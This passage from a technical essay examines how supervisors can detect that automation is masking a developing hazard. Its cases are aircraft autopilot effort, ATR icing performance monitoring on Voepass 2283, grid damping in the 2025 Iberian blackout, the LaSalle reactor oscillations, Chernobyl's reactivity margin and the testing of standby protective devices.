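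In its training manual, Boeing already treated the wheel's position as a measure of the problem. It told pilots to trim the rudder after an engine failure with the autopilot on, until the wheel was roughly centred. Doing so would have restored the autopilot's reserve, but pilots had to look at the wheel to know how much reserve was left.

### What counts as a lot of effort

To track control effort, engineers need only measure what the automation is commanding and know the most it can command, though that maximum can change. The force on an aileron depends roughly on the square of the airspeed, so between 250 and 225 knots the same wheel angle loses about a fifth of its effect. On the 747, extra ailerons that unlock below about 230 knots made up for some of this loss, but a gauge marked in degrees would still have overstated the reserve as the aircraft slowed. Engineers should divide the effort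 by the control authority available at that moment.

Effort also rises for harmless reasons. A gust can briefly require half the available aileron, so an alert should depend on how long the effort lasts as well as how high it is. While the failing engine was still running at low power, the autopilot held the wheel 6 to 10 degrees to the left for about a minute and a half. An alert set to trigger at "more than 6 degrees for 30 seconds" would probably have gone off before the engine flamed out, and most gusts would not have triggered it.

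The same sign appeared in a different control on Voepass flight 2283. CENIPA found that late in the cruise, the autopilot moved the elevator further and further nose-up to hold altitude, while the engine and propeller settings stayed the same. The aircraft was losing speed, so it needed a steeper angle to produce enough lift. Someone watching only the elevator could still underestimate such a trend, because on many aircraft an automatic trim system shifts part of a sustained load to another surface. An accurate measure has to add the effort from both surfaces.

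The Federal Aviation Administration's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes one acceptable way for manufacturers to show that autopilots and automatic thrust controls meet US rules. It treats a sustained roll command as a possible sign that the autopilot is compensating for something unusual, such as ice, a fuel imbalance or uneven thrust. If the autopilot disconnected in that condition, the aircraft could roll and surprise the pilot. The guidance therefore advises manufacturers to consider an alert that gives the crew time to take manual control before the autopilot disconnects. This advice closely fits flight 006, but it leaves manufacturers to decide how strong and how prolonged the roll command must be to trigger the alert.

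Control effort gives no warning of a failure that puts no load on the controls beforehand. The JetBlue A320 was flying normally in smooth air until its nose dropped, so its autopilot had nothing to compensate for.

### Showing the supervisor the command

One alternative to an alert is to let the supervisor see or feel the command all the time. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie tested both in *Embodied Supervision* (2024). A person standing in for the automation used a joystick to make a cursor follow a moving target. The supervisor's screen showed the cursor and three moving targets, and the supervisor had to press a key to indicate which target the cursor was following.

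The joystick set the cursor's speed, so it revealed where the cursor was going before the cursor got there. If the automation sets a speed u proportional to its distance from the target, then

target position ≈ y + u/K,

where y is the cursor's position and K is how strongly the automation reacts. With K at 4.3 per second, a cursor at 10 centimetres that moves right at 8.6 centimetres per second is probably chasing a target near 12. In a simulation, this estimate had an average error about 30% smaller than one based on the cursor alone.

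Ten people in their twenties then tried the task in three ways: seeing only the screen, also seeing a joystick that moved with the operator's, and resting a hand on that joystick and letting it move their hand.

| Copy of the command | Time on the correct target | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 s |
| Seen | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
| Felt | 88.3% | 0.49 s |

For accuracy, only the difference between seeing and feeling the joystick was statistically significant. The comparison with the no-copy condition is also uneven, because the person steering made larger errors whenever the two joysticks were linked. Participants said they ignored the visible joystick or found it distracting.

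This is thin evidence for haptic displays, and the task was to identify a target rather than notice that a controller was running out of authority. But it agrees with the aviation cases, where a moving control wheel in view did not help the crew with the leaking fuel tank or the crew of flight 006. Gilbert and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from a visible copy even when people were awake, undistracted and looking for an answer. A threshold alert is a safer choice for a long, dull watch because it does not depend on anyone monitoring the command.

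### A model of a healthy aircraft

ATR's Aircraft Performance Monitoring system is a working example of a residual. It produced the performance alerts recorded across the Voepass fleet. The French authority recommended the system in 2005 because some crews had stayed in severe icing, either without recognising it or by choice. EASA made it compulsory on the ATR 42 and 72 in 2009.

The system uses engine and flight data to estimate the aircraft's drag coefficient, which is its drag after allowing for speed and air density. It compares this with the value expected of a clean aircraft in the same conditions, and it compares the actual airspeed with the expected one. An alert requires both a drag residual and a loss of speed. CENIPA gives these thresholds for cruise:

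| Alert | Drag above expected | Speed | How it reaches the crew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise speed low | 10% | 10 knots below expected | Blue light, no sound |
| Degraded performance | 22%, or 28% | 20 knots below expected, or 15 | Amber light, master caution, chime |
| Increase speed | 22% | Within 10 knots of the icing minimum | Flashing amber light, master caution, chime |

Requiring both extra drag and a loss of speed before alerting reduces false alerts. The aircraft slows down when the pilot reduces power, but its drag coefficient stays close to the expected value, and turbulence can disturb the drag estimate for a few seconds while hardly slowing the aircraft. The requirement also delays the alert, because the extra drag appears before the aircraft loses speed.

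The system has to monitor whichever quantity the autopilot is not holding. In level cruise, the autopilot holds the altitude and ice reduces the speed. In a climb, it often holds the speed by lowering the nose, so ice reduces the rate of climb instead. Viala, Cizabuiroz and Jouas, in *Prevent Loss Of Control In Flight*, describe an ATR that climbed this way in icing conditions. It was gaining only 220 feet per minute when the second alert came on, and less than 100 at the third. By then the speed had also dropped, to 163 knots.

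Pilots can roughly calculate the residual climb rate, which is the rate that should remain at the top of the climb. The ATR presentation estimates it, in feet per minute, as ten times the difference between cruise speed and climb speed in knots. With a cruise speed of 207 knots and a climb speed of 170, that is 370 feet per minute. A lower rate is a reason to change the route. At 300 the crew should level off or descend, and at 100 they should declare an emergency and descend.

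### How much time the three levels provide

On Voepass 2283, the expected cruise speed was about 206 knots and the monitor's icing minimum was 161. The first alert could therefore come at 196 knots, the second at 191 or 186 depending on the drag, and the third at 171. When the second alert came, the aircraft was flying at 185 knots and losing about 10 knots a minute. At that rate, it would reach the minimum speed in about two and a half minutes.

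This spacing depends on the altitude. A heavy aircraft cruises closer to its minimum speed when it flies high, and Viala and colleagues compare a margin of 25 knots with one of 40 knots at a lower level. With a 25-knot margin, the threshold for the third alert is only 15 knots below cruise speed. The second alert comes after a loss of 15 or 20 knots, so the two would arrive at about the same time and the crew would lose the graded warning. ATR therefore advises crews to choose an altitude that leaves a 40-knot margin.

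### Forty-one minutes without an ice detection

The accident flight allows a direct comparison between a residual and a sensor built for the specific hazard. The ATR carries an electronic ice detector under its left wing, a probe that vibrates at a known frequency until ice changes it. CENIPA lists eight "cruise speed low" alerts, with times in UTC:

| Time | Speed below expected | Drag above expected | Ice detector |
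| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15:24:57 | 12 knots | 13.3% | Ice |
| 15:25:49 | 10 knots | 13.6% | Ice |
| 15:34:46 | 11 knots | 12.5% | Nothing |
| 15:51:58 | 15 knots | 15.5% | Nothing |
| 15:54:12 | 17 knots | 12.5% | Nothing |
| 16:00:12 | 11 knots | 12.9% | Nothing |
| 16:01:42 | 14 knots | 16.8% | Nothing |
| 16:18:42 | 15 knots | 16.5% | Ice |

Five of the alerts came during a period of about 41 minutes when the detector sensed no ice. All five were at the lowest level, a blue light with no sound, and the cockpit recording contains no sign that the crew noticed any of them.

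The detector's working cycle may explain the gap. When the detector senses ice, it heats the probe for 7 seconds to clear it, then checks for new ice for 60 seconds. If it finds none, the warning light goes out. When ice builds up slowly, the cycle of freezing and heating on the probe can keep the light off while the unheated parts of the aircraft keep collecting ice. The ATR manual warned operators about this weakness.

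CENIPA also mentions that ice from the earlier encounter may have stayed on the wings, since the crew had switched off the de-icing boots after a fault and nothing was removing it. If so, the detector's reading was correct, because no more ice was forming. Under either explanation, the two instruments were measuring different things. The detector senses whether ice is forming on a small probe that it keeps cleaning. The performance monitor measures the total effect of whatever is on the aircraft, which is closer to what determines whether it can keep flying.

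The residual was less useful for judging how much time was left. The first alert came 56 minutes before the most serious one, but the excess drag did not climb steadily over the next seven. It was 12.5% at 15:34 and still 12.5% twenty minutes later. Then it rose from 16.5% to 27% in under a minute, and to 44% by 16:20:57, when the third alert came on at 171 knots. A crew that plotted the residual would have known for most of an hour that something was wrong, but would have had no reason to expect what happened in the last two minutes.

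An alert is evidence that the margin is smaller than it should be, which is a reason to leave the icing layer while that is easy. It does not mean that an accident is likely. Nearly all of the Voepass flights with alerts landed safely, even though most of the alerts may have been correct about the drag.

### When the model is wrong

A residual is accurate only if the inputs to its model are accurate. ATR crews enter the take-off weight with a rotary selector, and the monitor then subtracts the fuel burned. On the accident flight the crew set 22 tonnes, but investigators calculated the weight at 21,665 kilograms. The monitor therefore used a weight 335 kilograms too high throughout the flight. Minimum speed rises with the square root of weight, so this raised the speed that triggers the third alert by about 1.3 knots and made the alert slightly early. If the weight entered were several tonnes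 too low, the alert would come dangerously late.

The model can also be inactive when the crew need it, as on the earlier Voepass flight that lost 20 knots without an alert. Viala and colleagues list an always-available monitor among ATR's planned improvements, along with better ice detection near 0°C. A model that keeps relearning what is normal from recent data can also miss a slow fault. If it updates every hour and the fault takes a day to develop, the model will come to treat the fault as normal and the residual will stay near zero.

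Residuals are usually the best choice when a hazard can take several forms with the same effect, because the model only needs to describe the healthy system. For a neural network, a novelty score serves a similar purpose by measuring how far an input lies from the training data.

### Slower recovery from disturbances

Automation can hold a system's average steady, but small disturbances such as gusts and changes in load still keep pushing the system away from its target. The way it returns contains information about its stability.

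Let x be the distance from the target. If the system returns at a rate r, then

dx/dt = −rx + random disturbances.

After a single push, x shrinks as exp(−rt). The correlation between two readings taken t seconds apart, called the autocorrelation, is also exp(−rt). The smaller r is, the more closely each reading resembles the one before, because the system has recovered less between them.

The readings also spread out more as recovery slows. Disturbances add variance at a constant rate, s, and recovery removes it at a rate of 2r times the variance, where r is the recovery rate. The two balance when the variance equals s/(2r), so halving the recovery rate doubles the variance.

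| Recovery rate r (per second) | Time to recover halfway | Autocorrelation over one second | Variance, relative to the first row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.4 s | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 s | 0.78 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 s | 0.90 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 13.9 s | 0.95 | 10 |

Scientists who study sudden collapses in ecosystems and the climate call this critical slowing down. It is an attractive indicator because an operator can calculate both figures from a good record of one fluctuating quantity, without a detailed model of the system.

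The warning tends to come late. In the simplest mathematical model of a sudden collapse, the rate at which the system recovers from small disturbances is proportional to the square root of the margin left before collapse. When three quarters of the margin has gone, the recovery rate has only halved and the variance has only doubled.

The variance also takes time to measure. Over a record of T seconds, its typical relative error is about √(2/rT). A one-minute record gives an error of 26% when r is 0.5, but 58% when r is 0.1. Reducing the error to 20% takes 100 seconds in the first case and more than eight minutes in the second. The measurement therefore takes longest when the system is closest to failure, and if the margin shrinks during those eight minutes, the result will be out of date by the time it is available.

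### False and missed warnings

Variance can rise without any loss of stability. If gusts become 2.2 times as strong, the variance rises about fivefold even though the aircraft recovers from each gust as quickly as before. It helps to check the autocorrelation too, because stronger gusts alone do not change it. But if the gusts also become longer, both figures rise and the operator gets a convincing false warning.

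Historical evidence may make warning signals look more reliable than they are. The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out in 2012 that researchers often test these signals on systems chosen because they had collapsed. They simulated populations that were not approaching any boundary but sometimes collapsed by chance. When they looked only at the runs that collapsed, the usual warning signals appeared more often than they should have. A supervisor should therefore check how often a proposed indicator also rose in records of systems that did not fail.

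Indicators fail to give warning when a disturbance pushes the system past its tipping point before its recovery has slowed. In 2010, Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen reported that the expected rise in variance and autocorrelation was absent before the abrupt warmings recorded in Greenland ice. They concluded that random fluctuations had probably triggered the warmings, which would make them very hard to predict. The engineering equivalent is a large power station that disconnects from the grid without notice.

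Automation adds a difficulty that does not arise in an ecosystem. In the tank example, the controller cancels small disturbances as quickly after nine minutes of fouling as after one. The recovery rate changes only when the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer respond, so tracking it would miss the fouling that the valve position reveals. But the valve position can average 30% while the controller swings the valve back and forth in growing cycles, and then the loss of damping is the only sign.

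### The Iberian blackout

Damping is a natural indicator for electricity grids, because generators hundreds of kilometres apart can swing against one another and operators can measure how long the swings take to fade. If the decay rate r falls from 0.06 to 0.01 per second, the time for a swing to halve rises from about 12 seconds to more than a minute. For a quantity that swings, engineers have to measure the decay of the peaks, because the simple autocorrelation in the table above also rises and falls with each cycle.

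On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. In the half-hour before the blackout, the grid had two periods of oscillation. The first, from 12:03 to 12:07, had about 0.6 swings per second and was mostly within Spain and Portugal. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, had 0.2 swings per second, with the Iberian grid swinging against the rest of the European grid.

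The operators saw both oscillations and took the standard measures. They connected extra lines, reduced exports to France and changed the settings of the direct-current link between the two countries, and the oscillations died away. An operator who judged the grid by its damping would have concluded at 12:22 that the danger had passed.

But these measures also raised the voltage, because they affected reactive power. This power flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing lasting work, and a surplus of it raises the voltage. A long line produces reactive power whenever it is connected, and consumes it in proportion to the square of the current it carries. Suppose a line produces 100 units and consumes 150 at full load, taking the other 50 from the grid. If the operator halves the current, the line consumes only 37.5 units and adds the remaining 62.5 to the surplus.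 Connecting more lines and exporting less power both add to the surplus in this way.

Plants and other equipment have to absorb surplus reactive power, and the amount they could still absorb is the reactive-power reserve. The Spanish grid had less usable reserve than it had on paper. Many solar and wind farms ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to ordinary power, so they did not absorb more when the voltage rose. The Spanish government's investigation also found that several conventional power stations scheduled to control voltage had absorbed less than the rules required, which their owners disputed.

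The voltage readings gave little warning. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of continental Europe, and the readings were still inside that range when the voltage began its final rise at about 12:32. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Its protection had reacted to high voltage on its lower-voltage side, while the 400-kilovolt side was still within limits. Further disconnections brought the loss to about 2,000 megawatts within 21 seconds. Each plant that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others, and by 12:33:24 the whole system was down.

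The control room could not see some of what mattered. In the minute before the Granada trip, demand on local networks appeared to rise by about 317 megawatts. Operators could not have told in that minute whether people were using more power or thousands of small rooftop solar units had switched off, and months later the panel still could not determine which had happened.

The damping accurately indicated one danger, but the response to it moved the grid towards another. A live display of usable reactive reserve, based on what plants were actually absorbing and how they responded to the voltage, would have been a better indicator of the second danger. It would have been most useful in the ten minutes after the oscillations stopped, because no one could have acted by hand in the 27 seconds between the Granada trip and the collapse.

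### Choosing between them

Most systems need more than one of these indicators, and the ones chosen should not share a weak input. If two alerts both depend on the weight the crew entered, an error in that weight can make both wrong.

| Indicator | What it needs | How early it changes | How it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control effort | The automation's command and its present limit | As soon as the automation starts to compensate; on flight 006, half the limit came two minutes before the captain took over | Gusts raise it; trim can hide it; the limit itself can shrink |
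| Residual | A model of the healthy system and accurate inputs | When the fault has a measurable effect; on Voepass 2283, 56 minutes before the most serious alert | Wrong inputs; a model that learns the fault; no guide to the time left |
| Slowing recovery or falling damping | A long, frequent record of small disturbances | Often only when most of the margin has gone | Stronger or longer disturbances imitate it; sudden shocks and good control bypass it |
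| Reserve | What each source can really deliver | Before the controlled quantity leaves its normal range | Reserve on paper may not respond; small sources may be invisible |

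## Setting limits and automatic protection where no indicator can be trusted

When no indicator gives a trustworthy warning in time, engineers can forbid operators from entering the dangerous region, keep a fixed margin from its edge, or install a device that acts automatically. The nuclear industry has used all three. In 1988 an automatic trip shut down an unstable reactor in Illinois before it was damaged. In 1986 the operators at Chernobyl crossed a written limit on a quantity they could not read in time.

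### Seven minutes at LaSalle

In a boiling-water reactor, water enters at the bottom of the core, boils on the way up and leaves as steam for the turbine. The water also slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, so steam bubbles in the core reduce the power. Operators can therefore control the power with the recirculation pumps as well as the control rods. Faster pumping sweeps bubbles out of the core and raises the power, and slower pumping lowers it.

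LaSalle Unit 2 was running at 84% power on 9 March 1988 when a technician testing a water-level instrument opened the wrong valves. Correcting the mistake sent a pressure pulse to neighbouring instruments, which registered low water and stopped both recirculation pumps. Designers intended that response as a backup, because cutting the flow cuts the power even if the control rods fail to go in. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent a team to investigate, and the NRC's *Augmented Inspection Team Report* (1988) gives the sequence:

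| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | Power settles at about 40% |
| 4 minutes | Water entering the reactor is 25°C cooler; power creeps up to about 43% |
| 4.8 minutes | Power begins to swing |
| About 6 minutes | Operators try twice to restart a pump |
| Just under 7 minutes | Power reaches 118% and the reactor shuts down automatically |

The power reading was steady for more than four minutes, at about half its earlier level. But the control rods were still positioned for high power, so the core was producing a lot of heat for very little flow. The drop in power had also cut off the steam that warms the incoming water. The colder water formed fewer bubbles, which raised the power and reduced the margin further.

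The swings came from a delay. Extra steam holds back the flow and lowers the power. Less steam then forms, cold water flows in more easily, and the power rises again. A change in the steam takes about two seconds to travel up the core, so each correction arrives late. If the corrections are also strong enough, each swing is larger than the one before.

The control-room charts showed the power swinging between 25% and 50% every two or three seconds, but their pens moved too slowly to record the full swings. A faster recorder, which the operators could not see, registered swings between 20% and 95%. The inspectors estimated that by the end each swing covered at least 100 percentage points.

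The operators recognised the instability but were unsure how to stop it. Their procedures required them to leave the unstable region but did not explain how, and the plant's licence allowed six hours to shut down after the loss of both pumps. They considered inserting rods in the usual order, inserting a special group of rods, restarting a pump, or ordering a scram, the rapid insertion of all the control rods. They wanted to avoid a scram, so they tried the pump, which would not start. This may have been lucky, because a restart would have pushed more cold water into an unstable core, according to *AEOD Concerns Regarding the Power Oscillation Event at LaSalle 2 (BWR-5)* (1988), from the NRC's office for analysing operating experience. The operators were preparing to scram the reactor by hand when the automatic system did it.

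A lower automatic trip, at 51% power when the pumps are off, did nothing, although the power passed 51% every couple of seconds. Its circuit averaged the signal over about six seconds so that harmless spikes would not shut the plant down. Such a circuit multiplies a swing of frequency f by

1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²),

where τ is the averaging time. With f at 0.45 swings per second and τ at 6 seconds, the result is about 1/17, so a swing of 100 percentage points shrinks to about 6. The inspectors found that the averaged signal peaked at 42% to 45%.

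Heat also takes six or seven seconds to pass from the fuel to its metal cladding, and this delay smoothed out most of the swings before they could do harm. The inspectors found no fuel damage.

### The decay ratio

Nuclear engineers express damping as a decay ratio, the size of one swing divided by the size of the swing before it. A ratio below 1 means that a disturbance dies away. At exactly 1 the swings persist, and above 1 they grow. For an initial swing of 10 percentage points:

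| Decay ratio | Next swing | Fifth swing after the first, about 11 seconds later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 25 |

Early boiling-water reactors had design ratios below 0.5. Later cores packed more power into the same space, and their ratios moved closer to 1. The NRC accepted a calculated ratio below 0.8 as evidence of stability. It put the uncertainty of the method used by General Electric, the reactors' designer, at 20%, so if the calculated ratio was 0.8, the true value could be as high as 0.96, which is still stable.

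LaSalle's calculated ratio was 0.60, or 0.72 with the uncertainty added. On 9 March the true ratio was at least 1.0. General Electric repeated the analysis with data from the event and found that the result depended strongly on the core's power distribution and on the exact power, flow and water temperature. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 88-39* (1988) concluded that a ratio calculated for licensing is not a reliable sign that a core will stay stable in all conditions.

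In 1984 General Electric had recommended that operators insert control rods immediately after a recirculation pump stopped. LaSalle's owner left this advice out of its procedures and training because the miscalculated ratio suggested a wide safety margin.

Operators could not easily have measured the ratio themselves. The power signal of a healthy reactor at full power can fluctuate by up to 10%, so small swings look ordinary. At LaSalle, the stability also changed within five minutes, and a reliable estimate of weak damping can take longer than that.

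### Forbidding part of the map

The operators could still read power and flow well enough to know roughly the reactor's operating state. Engineers can plot these two quantities on a power-flow map and mark an exclusion region in the corner with high power and low flow. Applying this limit does not require knowing the current decay ratio. Developers of learned systems, such as driver-assistance software, do something similar when they limit the roads and weather in which the software may operate.

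With the control rods fixed, a change in flow moves the reactor along a curve called a rod line, named for the power the reactor would reach at full flow. LaSalle was on the 99% line, and when the pumps stopped it moved down that line into the unstable corner. Inserting rods moves the reactor to a lower line. If power at a given flow is roughly proportional to the rod line, moving from the 99% line to the 80% line would have reduced LaSalle's 40% power to about 32%.

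The NRC's operating-experience office recommended three rules:

- If flow drops or another event carries the reactor into a potentially unstable region, immediately insert rods to get below the 80% line.
- Raise the flow during start-up, and insert some rods before reducing the flow below 50% during shutdown, so that the normal route avoids the region.
- If these steps do not prevent or stop the oscillations, scram the reactor.

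At LaSalle, the recirculation pumps stopped and the reactor entered the exclusion region within seconds, so a rule that only forbade entry would not have helped. The NRC analysts found 167 events since 1980 in which one or two recirculation pumps had stopped while a US boiling-water reactor was running. Operators therefore need a procedure for leaving the region that they can follow without any analysis. The analysts preferred a simple instruction to insert control rods over reliance on the operator's memory.

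How quickly to scram is harder to decide, because a scram stops electricity generation and puts the plant through rapid temperature changes. LaSalle restarted under a temporary order to scram whenever both pumps stopped. The inspectors later supported a less drastic procedure, in which operators immediately insert a preselected group of rods and scram if they suspect instability. They expected operators would usually have more than five minutes. But that procedure depends on operators recognising oscillations on instruments that had understated them. The temporary order doesn't require that judgement, which is a strong argument for it until the plant has better detection.

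The new procedure gave operators two minutes to end an instability before a scram if one or both pumps were running. At LaSalle, with no pumps running, about two minutes passed between the first visible swings and the automatic trip. The two-minute limit is reasonable only if swings grow more slowly when a pump is running, which the operator may not be able to check.

Exclusion regions also need testing against experience. At one foreign reactor in 1982, the power swung by 75% of its average after operators moved a single rod. In Bulletin 88-07, the NRC (1988) asked every operator of a boiling-water reactor to make sure it had adequate procedures, instruments and training. Another oscillation occurred at the WNP-2 plant in Washington State in August 1992. The NRC sent a team because the event looked similar to the one at LaSalle (*Inspection Report 50-397/92-30*, 1992).

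### Detecting the oscillation automatically

An automatic detector can act on the pattern of the swings before they become large. Many US boiling-water reactors later gained monitors that look for peaks that recur at the regular interval typical of this instability. The monitor counts consecutive peaks that fit the pattern and trips the reactor when both the count and the size of the swings pass their limits. Random noise seldom has a regular rhythm, so the size limit can be much lower than 118% power. Engineers usually arm the trip only in the part of the map where instability is possible, which reduces false trips.

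Suppose the power averages 43% and swings 1 percentage point either side, with a decay ratio of 1.1 and 0.45 swings per second. The swings would reach 5 points either side after about 38 seconds. If they kept growing at the same rate, they would reach 75 points after about 100 seconds and set off the trip at 118%. A detector with its limit at 5 points would therefore act about a minute before the trip.

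The detector should use local measurements because the two halves of a core can swing in opposite directions. If one half rises by 30 points while the other falls by 30, the average does not change. Engineers saw this kind of oscillation during tests at a foreign reactor in 1983. According to the LaSalle inspectors, local swings in such cases have been more than seven times as large as swings in the average. A trip based on the average would act late or not at all.

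### A written limit at Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons and the cooling water mainly absorbs them. When more of the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons and power could rise, the opposite of the effect at LaSalle. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992) revised the same expert group's earlier account, which had put most of the blame on the operators.

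A central quantity in the revised account is the operating reactivity margin. Reactivity measures how strongly the core tends to raise its own power. The margin is the extra reactivity the core would gain if operators withdrew every control rod, counted in standard rods. A margin of 30 means the rods in the core absorb as much as 30 standard rods would. A low margin means operators have already withdrawn most of the control rods.

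According to Nuclear Engineering International, an RBMK in steady operation normally had a margin of 28 to 32 rods. Below 26, the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut down. A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report forms part of INSAG-7, found these values for Chernobyl:

| Time | Margin |
| --- | --- |
| 25 April 1986, 01:06 | 31 rods |
| 25 April, 07:10 | 13.2 rods |
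| 25 April, 15:20 | 16.8 rods |
| 25 April, 23:10 | 26 rods |
| 26 April, 01:22:30 | 8 rods, calculated after the accident |

The crew were preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a loss of electricity. Lowering the reactor's power had let xenon, which absorbs neutrons, build up in the fuel, so the operators had to withdraw rods to keep the power up. As in the fouled tank, the problem was masked, because the power was steady at 200 megawatts from about 01:03 while the reserve of rods in the core was running out.

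The margin would have shown this, but nobody could read it in time. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk collected some 4,000 measurements and took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin. The reactor's emergency protection did not use the margin, and no alarm sounded when it was too low. The computer also became unreliable during the test. The IAEA experts think the operator probably did not know the margin's value during the critical period.

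### When shutting down adds power

The low margin was dangerous partly because it made the reactor respond more strongly to steam. It also changed how the reactor responded to a shutdown. Each control rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing section. When operators fully withdrew a rod, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came back down, the graphite replaced this water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing section arrived.

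Calculations made after the accident show how much the effect depended on the margin:

| Margin when the emergency shutdown begins | Early effect on the reaction |
| --- | --- |
| About 30 rods | Slows it strongly |
| About 15 rods | Slows it only weakly during the first 6 seconds |
| 7 rods | Speeds it up during the first 8 seconds |

The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. An operator pressed the emergency button at 01:23:40. Within three seconds the system signalled that the power was too high and rising too fast. Six seconds later it signalled rising pressure around the core, a sign that fuel channels had ruptured. The IAEA experts think the effect of the rods was probably decisive, but say nobody knows for certain what started the surge. A change in the flow of cooling water may have contributed.

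Engineers had measured the rod effect in 1983, during the start-up of Chernobyl's Unit 4 and of another RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised design changes and a limit on fully withdrawing the rods, but neither followed. The experts found a widespread belief that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

The written limit failed for several reasons that a supervisor can check for in other systems. The crew could not see the quantity it limited. They also thought it was meant to leave enough rods for evening out the power across the core, and did not know that crossing it could make an emergency shutdown dangerous. The reactor had run below 15 rods for hours the previous day without obvious harm, so they had little reason to think otherwise. The limit was also too low, because even at 15 rods the shutdown was weak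 at first. And because the margin was a total, it did not show whether each rod was far enough into the core to act quickly.

An automatic trip on the margin could have helped, but only if the threshold was high enough. A trip at 7 rods would have started the same rod insertion that sped up the reaction. Automatic protection has to act while it can still shut the system down safely. The IAEA's bulletin lists the failure to include the margin in reactor protection among the main causes of the accident.

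After the accident, the authorities raised the minimum margin to 30 rods and had the current margin calculated every five minutes and displayed in the control room. They also stopped operators from fully withdrawing the rods, cut the insertion time to 12 seconds, and added a separate group of 24 fast rods that act in under 2.5 seconds. Because these changes improved the shutdown as well as the display, safety no longer depends entirely on the crew keeping the margin above the minimum. The IAEA experts still criticised the crew for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power.

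### A fixed margin for flying in ice

In icing conditions, an aircraft's crew can measure airspeed accurately but cannot tell how much speed the aircraft will lose to ice in the next few minutes. ATR therefore limits the flight level in these conditions to one that leaves a 40-knot margin between predicted cruise speed and minimum icing speed. The crew can work out this limit from weight, altitude and temperature before they enter the cloud, without detecting any ice.

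Suppose the minimum icing speed is 160 knots. If the predicted cruise speed is 203 knots at 17,000 feet and 194 at 19,000, the margins are 43 and 34 knots, so the crew must stay at the lower level. Flying lower usually burns more fuel, but it gives the crew more time. Voepass flight 2283 was losing 10 knots a minute when its second alert came on, and at that rate a 40-knot margin lasts four minutes.

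CENIPA's figures for the four other Voepass flights suggest that the airline often flew with a smaller margin. Expected cruise speed exceeded minimum icing speed by 35, 42, 34 and 36 knots, so only one flight had the full margin, and it still came within a knot of the minimum. On the accident flight, the difference was about 45 knots. A fixed margin covers a limited loss of speed, and continuing ice can use up any margin the aircraft can carry. The rule has to include a point at which the crew leave the ice, as well as a speed at which they may enter it.

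Automatic protection does not remove the need for limits. The ATR's stall protection warns the pilots as the wing nears its stalling angle, and can push the nose down if the angle keeps increasing. CENIPA found that nobody could guarantee the system would act at the correct angles in severe icing, which is outside the conditions the aircraft is certified for. Ice lowers the stalling angle, so the protection may act too late, and the crew therefore have to stay out of severe icing.

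### Keeping protection separate from control

Protection is weaker when it shares parts with the system it protects. At Chernobyl, operators used the same type of rod to adjust the power and to shut the reactor down, and could reassign emergency rods to routine control. Withdrawing rods to maintain power therefore weakened the shutdown. Operators could also disable some protective functions by connecting wires between accessible terminals. Later reactors of this type required two keys to bypass such functions.

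At the Large Hadron Collider, the ATLAS experiment has a separate, redundant safety system that can shut equipment down whatever the routine controls are doing. Sakharov argues that such protection can widen the range in which people operate a machine, because they can approach a boundary while relying less on every component working normally. This is a benefit if the protection works, but it also means the machine spends more time in conditions where a failure of the protection would matter.

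### Testing a device that normally does nothing

An emergency trip is a standby function, which means it acts only on demand. It may go unused for years, and it can break in that time without affecting daily operation. A fault like this, which goes unnoticed until a test or a real demand reveals it, is called a hidden failure. Testing is the only way to find one before the function is needed.

Suppose a device fails at random, on average once every M hours, and staff test it every T hours. If it was working at the last test, the probability that it has failed t hours later is

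1 − exp(−t/M),

which is close to t/M when t is much smaller than M. This probability rises from zero just after one test to T/M just before the next. Its average over the interval is

(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ (t/M) dt = T/(2M).

A protective device's average unavailability is the share of time it is broken without anyone knowing. With a test every 1,000 hours and a failure every 50,000 hours on average, it is 1,000/(2 × 50,000), or 1%. If the plant needs the device once a year, it can expect about one unprotected emergency every hundred years.

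The formula assumes a constant failure rate, so it does not suit a device that wears out. It also assumes that demands come at random, that the test finds every fault without causing one, and that testing and repair take no time. These last assumptions often fail in practice.

Suppose the test finds only 90% of faults, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The faults the test can find still contribute about 0.9%, but the hidden ones contribute about 8%, for a total of roughly 9%. Testing more often would hardly reduce that total. Staff would do better to look for what the test leaves out, such as a sensor they bypass or a valve they command but never see move.

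Testing also takes time. If each test puts the device out of service for 5 hours, the average unavailability is about T/(2M) + 5/T:

| Hours between tests | Hidden failures | Time spent testing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 700 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Tests with a legitimate purpose can also cause accidents. The technician at LaSalle was checking an instrument that starts an emergency cooling system, and the crew at Chernobyl were testing an emergency power supply. The plan for such a test should state the conditions in which staff must stop. If the system will not reach the planned state, nobody should change the plan during the test.

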